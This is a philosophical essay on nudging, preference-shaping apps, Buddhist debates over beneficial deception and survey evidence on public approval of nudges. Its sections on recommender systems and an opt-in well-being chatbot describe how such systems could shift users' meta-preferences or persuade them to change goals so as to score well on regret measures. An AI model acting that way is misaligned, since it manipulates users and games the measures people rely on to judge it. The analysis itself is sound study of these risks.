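Thaler and Sunstein's test relies on people's own judgement, which designers may ignore or misread. In *Paternalisms and Nudges*, Scoccia (2019) discusses libertarian critics who say that smoking and overeating are often perfectly rational, so nudges against them impose ends people reject. He finds it difficult to say whether the behaviour is rational, but he agrees that Thaler and Sunstein don't take people's true preferences seriously enough. The developers could make the same mistake by assuming that anyone who buys a coat at midnight has given in to temptation. Some people have, but a nurse who works late shifts may enjoy choosing clothes when her children are asleep.

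In *For Your Own Good*, Lichtenberg (2016) doubts that people always have true preferences. What people want depends partly on what others offer them. If customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever comes first, its manager can't arrange the food to match what they would have chosen on their own. Lichtenberg also points out that desires conflict. She wants to eat cake and to be healthy in old age, so it isn't obvious that a manager who puts the salad first acts against her will.

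Thaler and Sunstein argue that designers can't avoid influencing choices. Critics reply that influencing choices can also change preferences over time. Hiding the burgers in a cafeteria for one lunch won't change anyone's tastes, but hiding them for years may, because people often come to like what they see repeatedly and treat a default as advice. If being unable to avoid influence helps justify steering people's choices for their own good, it should also help justify steering their preferences. Libertarian paternalists must then either stop claiming to leave people's ends alone or stop using this argument to defend ordinary nudges.

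One proposed solution draws on John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Governments could steer unsettled preferences towards these goods. They could follow firmly held preferences that were compatible with fair institutions, as long as doing so didn't reduce people's share of primary goods. Citizens would settle conflicts between the goods through democratic debate.

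By this standard, an app might show new users inexpensive hobbies by default, but it shouldn't try to change Ruth's love of cameras, because her preference is firm and harms neither her health nor her savings. Non-attachment also isn't obviously a primary good, since people who want to win a race or finish a novel may need a good deal of craving. And a company can't claim democratic authority when its users never had a democratic debate.

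### Hanna's defence of shaping preferences

Hanna (2015), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences*, is less worried about influencing desires. He recognises that people are most likely to call paternalism manipulative when it shapes the desires themselves, but he argues that most of the preference-shaping nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend don't make deliberation worse, so they aren't manipulative by his definition. He also argues that more troubling methods, such as subliminal messages, pose no special threat to the case for paternalism.

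Hanna's defence works for an app that reminds Mira how briefly her last three coats pleased her, but it doesn't fully answer Ruth. Suppose the app replaces the auction listings in her feed with accurate, thoughtful essays about letting go of possessions, and after a year she sells her collection. The essays may have helped her deliberate better, but she could still complain that the developers set out to change a desire that was none of their business.

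Hanna could reply that paternalism is justified if the change is good for Ruth. The developers would then have to show that her life is better without her cameras. That is much harder to establish than that Mira wants to buy fewer coats, because Mira has told them so.

Changing people's desires without being asked isn't always objectionable. Lichtenberg describes an experiment in which researchers showed people in remote Ethiopian villages documentaries about others nearby who had escaped poverty. Six months later, the viewers had higher aspirations, and there were small positive effects on their savings and their children's schooling. The viewers hadn't asked for higher aspirations, but few people would say the researchers wronged them.

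Lichtenberg asks whether the researchers should also have shown films about people who had tried and failed, and thinks this would be a peculiar requirement. She is probably right about a few short films that open up new possibilities. The essays in Ruth's feed are different because they work against something she already loves, and the app can keep adjusting them until she gives it up.

### Why shaping a choice can be more intrusive than a penalty

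A gentler influence isn't necessarily less intrusive. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who distinguish freedom, which depends on the alternatives a person can choose, from autonomy, which is the control she has over her own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge can reduce her autonomy while barely affecting her freedom.

Hausman and Welch imagine that subliminal messages are highly effective and that a government flashes "Brush your teeth!" during popular television programmes. They compare this with punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts. A driver who resents the law still chooses to wear the belt, although the law has limited his options. The viewer loses some control over how he makes up his mind. Hausman and Welch therefore think the messages may threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than the penalty does.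 They call shaping people's choices for their own benefit "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it reduces this control.

Their comparison applies even more clearly to desires. Suppose one version of the app blocks auction sites after 10 p.m., and another gradually weakens Ruth's interest in cameras. The block would annoy her, but she would know what was stopping her, would still love cameras and could delete the app. The second version could remove the desire that would have led her to object.

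This doesn't make the block a good idea. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* describes coercive paternalists who ask why governments should use nudges that do little good instead of solving the problem. One of them, Sarah Conly, would require the benefits of coercion to outweigh its drawbacks. Blocking auction sites might pass that test for someone who is ruining herself, but for Ruth it has an obvious drawback and no clear benefit.

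Hausman and Welch do not reject all nudges either. They accept influence that nobody can avoid, and they object less to a nudge when people's decisions would have been just as distorted without it. They also approve of measures such as cooling-off periods, which counteract hasty decisions without pushing people towards a particular choice. A 24-hour pause before large purchases would give Mira time to reconsider a coat and let Ruth buy her camera the next day, although Ruth could miss an auction that ended in the meantime.

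Lichtenberg objects that even information is rarely neutral. She retells a lawyer's account of advising a housekeeper charged with leaving the scene of a minor accident. He explained the advantages of a plea deal, then the disadvantages, and ended by saying that it "wouldn't be total justice". The housekeeper was ready to refuse. A colleague then went over the same considerations in a different order, left out the remark about justice and described the remote possibility of jail in slightly more detail. This time the housekeeper accepted the deal.

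An app that explains craving to collectors also has to present its points in some order, and that order may affect what they decide. Hausman and Welch concede that when people think they are persuading others rationally, a soft smile or an air of authority may be part of what persuades. But they see a great difference between trying to persuade someone with facts and taking advantage of her inattention. Developers can respect that difference by choosing the order that makes the explanation clearest rather than the one that leads the most collectors to sell.

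### Approval that the system helped to produce

Suppose Ruth sells her cameras and says a year later that she is glad. She now seems better off as judged by herself, but, like the shopper after a year of alerts, she is judging by preferences that the app helped to form. Thaler and Sunstein justified nudging on the basis that people's own preferences would guide the nudge. Costella argues, in a critique of nudging, that this justification is incompatible with preferences that the nudge itself produced.

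The engagement system could pass the same test by doing the opposite and making Ruth a more obsessive collector, who watches auction videos for four hours a night and says she has never been happier. Ruth would then approve of the change whichever app made it, so her approval can't show which change was better for her.

If an app would lead 90% of its users to approve of a change whether or not it was good for them, their approval is not evidence that the change was good. Objections are more informative because users raise them despite the app's influence, as Ruth would if she still resented losing her hobby after a year of essays praising simplicity.

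Later approval can still carry some weight. A child whose parents pay him to read may come to love books and be grateful. His gratitude is more convincing if he can say what he enjoys about books and has met people who prefer other things. Ruth's approval would likewise be more convincing if she had formed it away from the app and after talking to other collectors.

### Three tests for three users

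Developers of recommender systems could ask users to approve a change in their preferences before or after it happens, or they could look at users' meta-preferences, meaning what users want to want. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, recommend using meta-preferences because people welcome some changes in taste. One of the two researchers, for instance, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.

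Suppose a third user, Dana, loves clothes and worries about money. She wants the app's help when her credit card bill arrives, but wants it to leave her alone when the sales begin. The table shows whether each test supports weakening the desires of Mira, Ruth and Dana.

| | Mira wants to crave less | Dana is torn | Ruth values her passion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before | Yes | Depends on when the app asks | No |
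| Approval after the desire has weakened | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Approval by meta-preference | Yes | Unclear | No |

Approval afterwards is the only test that would support changing Ruth, and it is the one the app can most easily influence. The other two tests give the same result for her, but their results can differ in other cases. For example, a user might accept a programme called "Calmer evenings" without wanting to lose her interest in clothes.

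Ashton and Franklin observe that people also have preferences about how their preferences change, so Mira's meta-preference doesn't mean she would accept every way of changing her urges. She may be happy to learn why her urges fade but unwilling to have an app make her feel guilty. They add that people can have guilty pleasures they don't want to lose, so a user who says she is embarrassed by her shopping hasn't asked anyone to stop her enjoying it.

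Dana's case is harder because she might have no meta-preference that resolves her conflict. She might want both a red coat and a cleared debt, without wanting to stop wanting either. As Lichtenberg says of cake and health, these can be two ordinary desires, neither of which is about the other. The app could show Dana her card balance before she pays, or offer a pause. Either would help her decide while leaving both desires alone, so the app wouldn't be choosing for her what she should care about.

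Ashton and Franklin suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it should ask her before showing it. They compare this with film classifications, which warn viewers about content in advance. But they acknowledge that a system could get around this by first changing people's meta-preferences so that they approve of later changes to their preferences. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences but don't know how easily a system could alter them.

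The non-attachment system could exploit this loophole without anyone planning it. After weeks of articles about simple living, Ruth might start to wish she cared less about cameras, and then agree to let the app help. To guard against this, developers could record what users want when they sign up. If a user later asked for a change she had originally rejected, the developers could stop the articles for a few weeks and then ask her again. The wait would be unfair to Ruth if she had changed her mind for good reasons of her own, but a few weeks' delay is a smaller mistake than taking away a passion she would otherwise have kept.

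### An opt-in well-being mode

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a way to offer such help with consent. It argues that companies should provide at least one chatbot mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. Users would have to opt in, and the ordinary mode would remain available. A user could choose a "concierge" that does what she asks, a "collaborator" that thinks with her or a "coach" that challenges her.

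When the chatbot disagreed with a user, it would briefly explain why, using her stated goals or the relevant evidence. She could overrule it, change her goal or switch modes. Companies would disclose what each mode was trained to achieve. These rules would suit Mira, who could ask for a coach and tell it she wanted to buy fewer clothes. They would also give Ruth some protection. If she had never said she wanted to care less about cameras, a coach could hardly give that goal as its reason for discouraging her.

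But Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people. They want companies to audit these design choices too. For example, labelling one button "Help me flourish" and the other "Just agree with me" would give people a choice but make the designers' preference clear.

The proposed measures of success raise the circularity problem again. Anderson and colleagues would check on users days or weeks later for outcomes such as reduced regret, greater clarity and progress towards their goals. They suggest that developers could eventually train a chatbot to prefer whole conversations that lead to less regret. If a coach persuaded Ruth that possessions don't matter, she might sell her cameras and report no regret, and the training would reward the coach for persuading her.

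Progress towards goals users set before the coaching began would be a safer measure, because the chatbot couldn't improve its score by changing the goals. Developers could also count regret separately for people who had asked for a change and people who hadn't. Neither measure would prevent all unwanted influence, but each would make it harder for a chatbot to score well by changing the standards people use to judge it.

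The right to overrule the chatbot works best when a user can see what she is overruling. If a coach tells Mira not to buy a coat, she can read its reason and buy the coat anyway. But if a coach's examples slowly make Ruth's hobby seem childish, she may never notice anything to overrule. Dana's difficulty is different because her own wishes may conflict. She might ask for a coach on Sunday, then switch to a concierge on Friday night to order a dress. Anderson and colleagues' rules would let her switch. She might regret the dress, but the chatbot wouldn't have settled the conflict for her.

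## Buddhist arguments about misleading people for their benefit

The non-attachment system takes its goal from Buddhism, and Buddhists themselves disagree about whether a teacher may mislead people to free them from suffering.

### Intention and karma

In the Nibbedhika Sutta, an early discourse in the Pali canon, the Buddha identifies karma with intention (cetanā). Karma here means action that has moral consequences for the actor. So a surgeon who cuts a man to heal him acts differently from a robber who cuts him to get his wallet, even if the wounds look the same. This seems to favour judging an alert by what its developers wanted to achieve.

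Someone who tells a well-meant lie intends both to help and to make the other person believe something false. The Buddhist view that karma is intention doesn't settle which of these intentions matters more. A wish to help can also rest on confusion, and Buddhists count ignorance as one of the three poisons, along with greed and hatred.

*Ethical Implications of Upāya-Kauśalya* (Cheung, 2015) gives intention a vital role in Buddhist ethics, but the role depends on who is acting. In Cheung's reading, buddhas and arhats (people completely free from craving) no longer produce karma, so they may deceive people to help them. Bodhisattvas, who are still working to become buddhas for the benefit of all beings, may have enough good karma to balance the bad karma from a wrong act that serves a greater good. Cheung adds that the good doesn't simply cancel the bad. For bodhisattvas, this resembles the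 view that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, because something bad remains even when the act is justified.

### The burning house

Skilful means (upāya) are methods that a teacher adapts to what an audience can accept. The idea is central to Mahāyāna Buddhism, and its best-known illustration is a parable in the Lotus Sutra, one of the most popular Mahāyāna scriptures.

In the Wisdom Library translation of *The Lotus Sutra*, a rich old man's house catches fire while his children are playing inside. He thinks of carrying them out, but the only doorway is narrow and he is afraid they will fall and burn. He tells them to run, but they don't know what a fire is, so they go on playing. He then tells them that there are carts outside, drawn by a sheep, a deer and an ox, and that they will regret missing such rare toys. They push each other out of the way to get to the door. Once they are safe, he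 gives each child a large jewelled cart with a white ox, which is better than what he promised.

The father's methods are similar to those of the two apps. He knows what each child likes, and he makes them afraid of missing out. The children stay in the house because they are attached to their games, and his promise, like a meditation streak, uses one attachment to overcome another.

The Buddha asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the father has deceived the children. Śāriputra says he hasn't, because they escaped with their lives and received marvellous toys. He adds that the father would not have deceived them even if he had given them no cart, because he had already decided to save them by skilful means. The Buddha praises this answer. As translated in The Zen Gateway's *The Illuminated Lotus Sutra Chapter 3 Extract 5* (2021), Śāriputra denies that the man would have been "a speaker of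 falsehood".

The philosopher Amod Lele (2009) observes in *Of noble lies and skill in means* that the story contains little dishonesty, since the father promised carts and gave them. Śāriputra's claim about a father with no carts is harder to accept. His children would have run outside because of a false belief he wanted them to have. Most people would say that he deceived them and was right to do so. Śāriputra's answer makes better sense as a denial that the father did anything wrong, which addresses the evaluation question but leaves the identification question open.

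Cheung discusses another parable from the Lotus Sutra, in which the falsehood is plain. A physician comes home and finds that his children have swallowed poison. Some take his antidote, but the others are too confused to want it. He leaves the medicine with them, goes away and sends a messenger to tell them he is dead. Their grief brings them to their senses, they take the medicine, and he returns. In the sutra this father, too, is innocent of lying, although Cheung points out that he clearly told the messenger to lie.

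Both parables also defend a change of doctrine. The burning house stands for a world of birth, old age, sickness and death, and the father stands for the Buddha. The Buddha had taught his earlier followers to seek nirvana, and many believed they had reached it. He now tells them that this teaching was a skilful means of leading them towards becoming buddhas. Cheung reads the insistence that the physician didn't lie as a justification for this Mahāyāna innovation. That reading is a reason not to treat the parables as a general rule about honesty.

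When Śāriputra first hears the new teaching, he wonders whether Māra, a demonic tempter, is impersonating the Buddha to confuse him. He decides this can't be so because the Buddha teaches the real path and Māra does not. This reasoning helps only a pupil who can already recognise the real path. Others would have trouble telling a compassionate deceiver from a malicious one.

### Keown's objection and Goodman's reply

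In *Paternalism in the Lotus Sūtra* (1998), Damien Keown compares the sutra with modern medical ethics, which asks doctors to balance beneficence, or doing good, against respect for a patient's autonomy. Buddhist writers often picture the Buddha as a physician or a wise parent. Keown finds "an incipient moral paternalism" in how some Mahāyāna sources apply skilful means to ethics, because they give too much weight to beneficence and too little to autonomy.

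The parables partly hide this problem because the people deceived in them are children, some of whom have also been poisoned. The sutra's readers are mostly adults in their right minds. *Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra* (Goodman, 2011) distinguishes weak paternalism, which coerces or deceives people who aren't fully rational, from strong paternalism, which does the same to normal adults. The sutra's examples look like weak paternalism, but people today would consider its real-world applications strong paternalism.

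Goodman explains the gap by saying that Mahāyāna Buddhists see ordinary people as so irrational that they resemble the insane in the relevant respects. If so, deceiving an ordinary adult isn't very different from deceiving a child in a burning house. He contrasts this view with Kant's opposition to paternalism, which depends on an obligation to see other people as rational. He argues that recent psychology supports the sutra's picture of human beings better than Kant's.

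This reply weakens Keown's objection for people who really can't see a danger. But the same psychology applies to the deceiver. If a shopper misjudges what will make her happy, the designer who wants to correct her may misjudge it too. Goodman accepts a version of this point about governments. He argues that politicians aren't qualified to have such power over others, although some spiritual teachers may be morally permitted to deceive students for their benefit.

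People are also more irrational about some choices than others. Ruth can afford her old cameras and knows what she spends on them, so she isn't like a child who has never heard of fire. Evidence that people in general make mistakes doesn't show that she is making one about her cameras.

### The discourse to Prince Abhaya

In an early Pali discourse, which Thanissaro Bhikkhu translates as *To Prince Abhaya*, the Buddha takes a much stricter approach to speech. The leader of a rival religious order sends the prince to ask whether the Buddha would ever say things that others find disagreeable. If he says yes, the prince is to reply that he is no different from ordinary people. If he says no, the prince is to remind him that he upset his follower Devadatta by saying that Devadatta was bound for hell.

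The Buddha replies that the question has no simple yes-or-no answer. A baby boy is lying on the prince's lap, and the Buddha asks what the prince would do if the boy put a stick or a piece of gravel in his mouth. The prince says he would take it out, even if he drew blood, because he has sympathy for the child. The Buddha then explains which statements he himself would make. There are eight possible combinations of true or false, beneficial or not, and welcome or unwelcome, and he covers six of them:

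| The statement is... | Welcome to the listener | Unwelcome to the listener |
|---|---|---|
| true and beneficial | He says it at the proper time | He says it at the proper time |
| true but not beneficial | He doesn't say it | He doesn't say it |
| false and not beneficial | He doesn't say it | He doesn't say it |
| false but beneficial | He doesn't mention this case | He doesn't mention this case |

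Thanissaro points out the missing case and says the possibility "is not even entertained". Piya Tan's *Abhaya Rājakumāra Sutta* lists all eight combinations and labels the two missing ones simply as false speech.

The omission could mean that falsehoods never truly benefit anyone, or that they are wrong even if they do. It could also reflect the prince's question, which was about disagreeable words, not lies. The discourse contains no explicit ban on compassionate lies. But all the statements the Buddha says he would make are true, so the natural reading is that the discourse leaves no room for a helpful falsehood.

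On this view, compassion can justify hurting someone, as the prince might hurt the baby to stop him choking. In speech, it can justify telling a painful truth but not a lie. The non-attachment system could tell a shopper that she regretted eight of her last ten late-night purchases, even if she didn't want to hear it. It would also need to choose the proper time, which may be when she is calm enough to consider the figure rather than when she most often taps on notifications.

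It is less clear how the Buddha's three tests apply to the alert "Some people lose everything to a habit like this", which is literally true but misleading. The developers could argue that it is also beneficial. A developer could follow the exact wording of the discourse and still mislead people with carefully chosen facts.

### The mustard seed

The Pali tradition also has a story in which the Buddha seems to mislead someone. Cheung retells it from a commentary. Kisā Gotamī can't accept that her child is dead and carries the body around, asking for medicine. The Buddha tells her to bring him a little mustard seed from a house where nobody has ever died. She goes from door to door with new hope. Mustard seed is common, but every household has lost someone. She comes to accept her child's death and asks to become the Buddha's disciple.

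The Buddha's instruction to Kisā Gotamī may not count as a lie, because an instruction isn't true or false. Cheung nevertheless thinks the Buddha meant her to believe that she could find a house where no one had died, and that this deception may even be praiseworthy. The story is therefore hard to reconcile with a rule against all deception, though not with a rule against false statements.

The mustard seed story also differs from the physician's false report of his death, because Kisā Gotamī recovers by learning something true from her neighbours. False hope sends her to them, but what she learns gives her a good reason to accept that her child has died. The physician's children take their medicine because they falsely believe he has died. The alert about losing everything works like the physician's message, since a shopper who checked her savings would find less reason to be afraid.

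### Who may break the precept against lying

Buddhists undertake a precept against false speech, but some Mahāyāna texts allow bodhisattvas to break precepts out of compassion. Keown's 1992 book *The Nature of Buddhist Ethics* distinguishes two forms of skilful means, which Prebish (2013) explains in *Mahāyāna Ethics and American Buddhism*. A bodhisattva who uses skilful means must follow all the ethical rules before the seventh stage of the path, but from that stage onwards may set aside any of them to relieve suffering.

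On this account, a bodhisattva at an early stage may tailor a lesson to a frightened listener but may not lie to help him, while a bodhisattva at the seventh stage may do both. Both bodhisattvas are compassionate, so compassion alone can't explain the difference.

The Upāyakauśalya Sūtra, a scripture about breaking precepts in this way, ends with an instruction to keep its teaching secret from people with little merit. In one translation Cheung quotes, only a "Bodhisattva great hero" is fit to receive it. Cheung takes the warning seriously but suspects it is partly rhetorical, since people have copied and distributed the text openly.

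Keown and Peggy Morgan conclude that ordinary people shouldn't simply imitate these stories. Morgan argues that skilful means are for people who have already perfected their ethics and insight. Gene Reeves disagrees, because the bodhisattvas who use skilful means in the Lotus Sutra aren't all at an advanced stage. Cheung agrees with Reeves and adds that the parables are persuasive because readers can imagine doing the same. On this view, someone whose house is on fire should use the best means available to save lives.

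A rule that depends on someone's spiritual attainment is hard to apply because outsiders can't easily check that attainment. Prebish applies Keown's distinction to the apparently scandalous behaviour of Chögyam Trungpa and Richard Baker, two popular and controversial teachers in American Buddhism. He concludes that skilful means might explain conduct that looks improper if the teacher is truly accomplished, but that if a less realised person abuses the idea, such acts are "merely creative perversions of a noble ethical heritage". A student may be unable to tell which kind of teacher she has, and a teacher who overrates himself may not know either.

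### Deception by ordinary people

Lele is more worried about everyday life than about bodhisattvas. He points out that ordinary people may have to choose between telling a lie and leaving someone unmotivated to improve. Cheung gives the example of a woman who keeps postponing her decision to give up smoking. She is attracted to a man who doesn't smoke, and her friend considers telling her that he won't date smokers. The friend doesn't know whether this is true or, in a harsher version, knows that it is false.

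Cheung regards this as strong paternalism, because the smoker is a rational adult, and sets out what the friend should ask herself:

- Has the smoker asked for help in quitting, and is she asking now?
- Is the friend projecting her own wishes onto her?
- Is the deception necessary, or would something honest work?
- How will the smoker react if she finds out?

These questions address gaps in knowledge about how to help and about the person who needs help. Cheung illustrates both with an Italian aid project that taught Zambians to grow tomatoes in fertile soil. Hippos ate the crop overnight. The local people hadn't farmed there because they knew about the hippos. Ernesto Sirolli, who worked for the organisation behind the project, later founded another on the principle of going only where invited.

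By that principle, developers have a stronger case for helping Mira, who asked the app to help her stop buying clothes at night, than for trying to change Ruth. Cheung makes an exception for severe danger, as when children are in a burning house, but wanting another camera doesn't put anyone in that kind of danger.

### Whether wisdom and selflessness matter as well as the aim

Śāriputra's claim about the father with no carts is the best support for judging deception by its aim alone. But the father in the parable has more than a good aim. He can see the fire, knows his children, and has nothing to gain from tricking them. If any of these were missing, his defence would be weaker. For example, if he had only imagined the fire, he would have frightened or bribed his children out of their home for nothing.

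Gene Reeves says in *Appropriate Means* that skilful means are by definition free of self-interest. In the Lotus Sutra, he says, they are always for someone else's benefit, and he knows of no sutra in which anyone uses them to abandon a principle for personal gain. The person who helps may also benefit, however, so a company could earn money from an app that reduces craving without violating Reeves's condition. But if the company chose a misleading alert over an equally effective explanation because the alert sold more subscriptions, the alert would not count as skilful means.

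The Buddha's wisdom in these texts includes knowing what frees people from suffering. A forecast that a shopper will report less craving next week is much narrower knowledge, and it doesn't show that she would be better off. If wisdom matters only because it prevents mistakes, though, accurate predictions could partly replace it, and a system with years of data might have a better claim to mislead people than a kind but ignorant friend.

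Wisdom might also matter because it changes a person's motives. Someone who has overcome craving has no wish to win an argument, gain followers or feel needed, all of which can distort a sincere desire to help. Better predictions wouldn't free developers from these motives.

The discourse to Prince Abhaya and the Mahāyāna rules in Keown's account disagree most about whether the wisest people may lie. In the discourse, the Buddha says only what is true, while the Mahāyāna rules let a bodhisattva at the seventh stage lie. For anyone below that stage, both favour telling the truth. Developers defending the alert about losing everything would have to rely on Cheung's more permissive view of what ordinary people may do. They would also have to explain why deception was necessary, since the father in the burning house tried an honest warning first.

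## What surveys show about approval of nudges

Developers who want to defend the non-attachment system could also appeal to public opinion. In most countries surveyed, majorities approve of most nudges towards better health and cleaner energy. Respondents tend to care more about what a nudge leads to than about how it works, which seems to favour the system with the better aim.

### What Americans approved and rejected

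Sunstein's *Do People Like Nudges?* reports a nationally representative survey in which 563 Americans said whether they approved of 34 nudges. Majorities approved of 22, including calorie labels in chain restaurants (87%), graphic warnings on cigarette packets (74%), and a rule that large employers must enrol workers in a savings plan unless they opt out (71%).

Majorities rejected the other 12. Sunstein inferred their reasons from the pattern of answers:

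| Likely reason | Rejected nudges, with the share who approved |
|---|---|
| The purpose is illegitimate | A campaign calling criticism of the president unpatriotic (23%); registering voters as Democrats unless they object (26%); counting people as Christians in the census unless they object (21%) |
| It conflicts with most people's interests or values | Giving husbands their wives' surnames unless they object (24%); urging mothers of young children to stay at home (33%); a campaign telling people they can change gender and encouraging them to consider it (41%) |
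| People could lose money through inattention | Automatic donations to the Red Cross (27%), an animal welfare society (26%) or the United Way (24%); an automatic carbon charge on air tickets (36%) |
| It is manipulative | Subliminal cinema advertisements against smoking and overeating (41%) |
| Unclear | Labels on goods from communist countries (44%) |

The objection about inattention applies even when the cause is good. Someone who would never choose to give $50 to the Red Cross might give it because she overlooked a box on her tax return. People might raise the same objection to an app that weakened Ruth's love of cameras by default, since she could lose something she values without agreeing to it.

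One pair of survey questions closely resembles the two apps. When Sunstein asked about automatically giving wives their husbands' surnames, with the right to opt out, 58% approved. Only 24% approved of giving husbands their wives' surnames by the same method. Men and women gave the same answers. According to Sunstein, approval differed because only the first default fits what most couples want.

In a separate online study of 309 people, 69% approved of a savings scheme that members could leave, but only 19% approved of a compulsory one.

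### Keeping the aim and changing the method

*Do Europeans like nudges?* (Reisch and Sunstein, 2016) reports surveys on 15 policies, most of them taken from the American list. About 1,000 people responded in each of Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary and Italy, and about 2,000 in the United Kingdom. Reisch and Sunstein found broad support for 12 policies and broad opposition to three: automatic donations to the Red Cross, the automatic carbon charge and subliminal advertising. Some countries were exceptions. Only 48% of Danes wanted a law requiring large grocery stores to display healthy food prominently, and 54% of Italians approved of the subliminal advertisements.

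The European and American surveys both included a second cinema item, a requirement to show ordinary public education messages against smoking and overeating. Comparing the answers gives a rough idea of how much support a policy loses when its message is hidden:

| Country | Approve of open messages | Approve of subliminal messages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 66% | 40% | 26 |
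| Italy | 77% | 54% | 23 |
| Germany | 63% | 42% | 21 |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 49% | 18 |
| United States | 53% | 41% | 12 |
| Denmark | 35% | 25% | 10 |
| Hungary | 40% | 37% | 3 |

Methods did affect approval, though hardly at all in the Hungarian figures. In the American survey, reversing the surname default changed approval by 34 points, while hiding the cinema message changed it by 12. But two pairs of questions are too few to show that aims generally matter more than methods. Some respondents may also have rejected the subliminal messages because they doubted the messages would work.

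### Three groups of countries

Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017), in *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, put the same 15 policies to about 1,000 people in each of eight more countries. They combined the results with the earlier surveys and sorted the countries into three groups:

- In the largest group, majorities approve of nudges that have legitimate aims and fit most people's interests and values. It includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Germany, France and Italy, and with some qualifications Brazil, Russia and South Africa.
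- In China and South Korea, large majorities approve of nearly everything, including the automatic donations that most other countries reject.
- In Denmark, Hungary and Japan, majorities usually approve, but by smaller margins.

Sunstein and his co-authors suspected that trust in government explained much of the difference, although Danes generally trust their government. They also warned that some Chinese respondents may have felt pressure to approve, despite a promise of anonymity.

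In *Trusting nudges?*, Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser (2018) surveyed people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States and found that those who trusted public institutions more were more likely to approve of nudges. For an otherwise average person, the estimated chance of approving of the government encouraging automatic enrolment in green energy was about 55% at the lowest level of trust and almost 95% at the highest.

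This correlation doesn't prove that trust causes approval. If trust does cause it, a meditation company with a kind reputation could win approval for an alert that people would reject from a video platform. This difference would be reasonable if the reputation were good evidence of how the company chose its messages, but people could also trust a company that didn't deserve it.

### Nudges for oneself and for other people

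A majority can approve of a nudge that the people it targets dislike. In the five-country survey, people who ate more meat were less supportive of a weekly meat-free day in public canteens, and smokers were less supportive of anti-smoking campaigns. Sunstein and colleagues conclude that people don't want to be nudged out of something they enjoy. They note that one might have expected the opposite, since smokers could welcome help quitting.

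This is a reason to look separately at the people whose desires the non-attachment system would change. If 70% of the public approved of an app that made collectors care less about their collections, most of those who approved might not collect anything. Approval from people with no interest in cameras wouldn't weaken Ruth's objection.

The wording of a question can hide this problem. Sunstein cites research by James Cornwell and David Krantz, who found that people support a nudge less when it is described as targeting "you" rather than "people in general". The questions in his own survey were implicitly about people in general. To learn what its users would accept, a company would need to ask them about their own habits.

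### Whether people prefer nudges that make them think

Psychologists often distinguish quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. A cafeteria that moves crisps out of easy reach relies on automatic behaviour, while one that displays nutritional information gives customers facts to consider. Sunstein describes a study in which Gidon Felsen and colleagues compared these two kinds of nudge among 2,775 people in Canada and the United States.

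The researchers asked people whether a nudge would make them more or less likely to accept a job at a company that used it. On a scale from 1 to 10, nudges that worked through conscious thought averaged around 8, and those that worked subconsciously averaged around 6. Respondents thought decisions made through conscious thought were more authentically their own, but the subconscious nudges still generally made them more likely to accept the job.

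The preference disappeared in one case, where people who wanted help with healthy eating liked both kinds of cafeteria equally. Felsen and colleagues suggest that these people may already have recognised that much of their eating was subconscious. They add that hidden influence might even enhance autonomy when it brings a person's decisions into line with her higher-order desires.

That reasoning fits Mira better than it fits Ruth, because Mira has asked for help to stop buying clothes at night. But Mira might not accept every automatic influence. Putting unhealthy food farther away in the cafeteria is gentler than sending a misleading alert. In most of Felsen's other scenarios, people who wanted help still preferred the nudge that worked through conscious thought.

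Janice Jung and Barbara Mellers found a similar preference when they asked Americans about 23 nudges. Respondents mostly supported versions that gave information more than versions that set defaults, although majorities often approved of both. In Sunstein's own surveys, majorities also preferred statistics about smoking to graphic warnings, and financial education to automatic enrolment. When he told respondents to assume that the automatic nudge was "significantly more effective", support for it typically rose by 10 to 14 percentage points. For voter registration and childhood obesity, majorities preferred the automatic nudge even without that assumption.

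The way researchers present the options also affects the answers. In *Are 'nudges' getting a fair shot?*, Davidai and Shafir (2018) found that people strongly preferred traditional measures, such as information campaigns, to nudges when they judged the two side by side, but that the preference was much weaker when they judged each on its own. Davidai and Shafir argue that earlier research had therefore exaggerated people's preference for policies that make them deliberate.

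A user of the non-attachment system normally sees one message at a time, so judging the guilt-inducing alert separately is closer to her experience, but it isn't obviously fairer. She might accept the alert as a harsh way of helping her. If she also saw the honest explanation that the developers could have sent, she might ask why they hadn't used it. Side-by-side comparison is more useful for deciding whether the alert is necessary, provided people also know how well each message works.

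### The same nudge under different politics

The most direct evidence about aims comes from Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*. They gave 462 American adults neutral descriptions of five nudges, each with a randomly chosen example. One nudge was telling people how others behave in the same situation. Some participants read that officials could use it to increase the number of wealthy people who claim tax breaks, while others read that it could increase the number of poor people who claim food assistance.

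The researchers asked participants to put the example aside and judge the nudge as a general approach. Participants rated how much they supported or opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. These six ratings were combined into one score. Liberals rated a nudge more favorably when its example served a liberal goal, and conservatives when it served a conservative goal. The expected difference was 0.62 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores varied) in favor of the liberal goal for very liberal participants, and 0.26 in favor of the conservative goal for very conservative participants.

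In the next experiment, 355 adults read about automatic enrolment in retirement savings. Some read that the Bush administration had enforced the law that encouraged it, and others that the Obama administration had. Both statements were true. Again, people judged the general method more favourably when they read about the president closer to their own politics. A sample of 107 senior state and local officials showed the same bias in favour of their own side's goals. So did 48 city mayors, although the statistical evidence for them was weaker.

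Liberals and conservatives rated nudges similarly when the descriptions named no political goal or sponsor. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that people confuse their attitudes to a method with their attitudes to its goal or sponsor.

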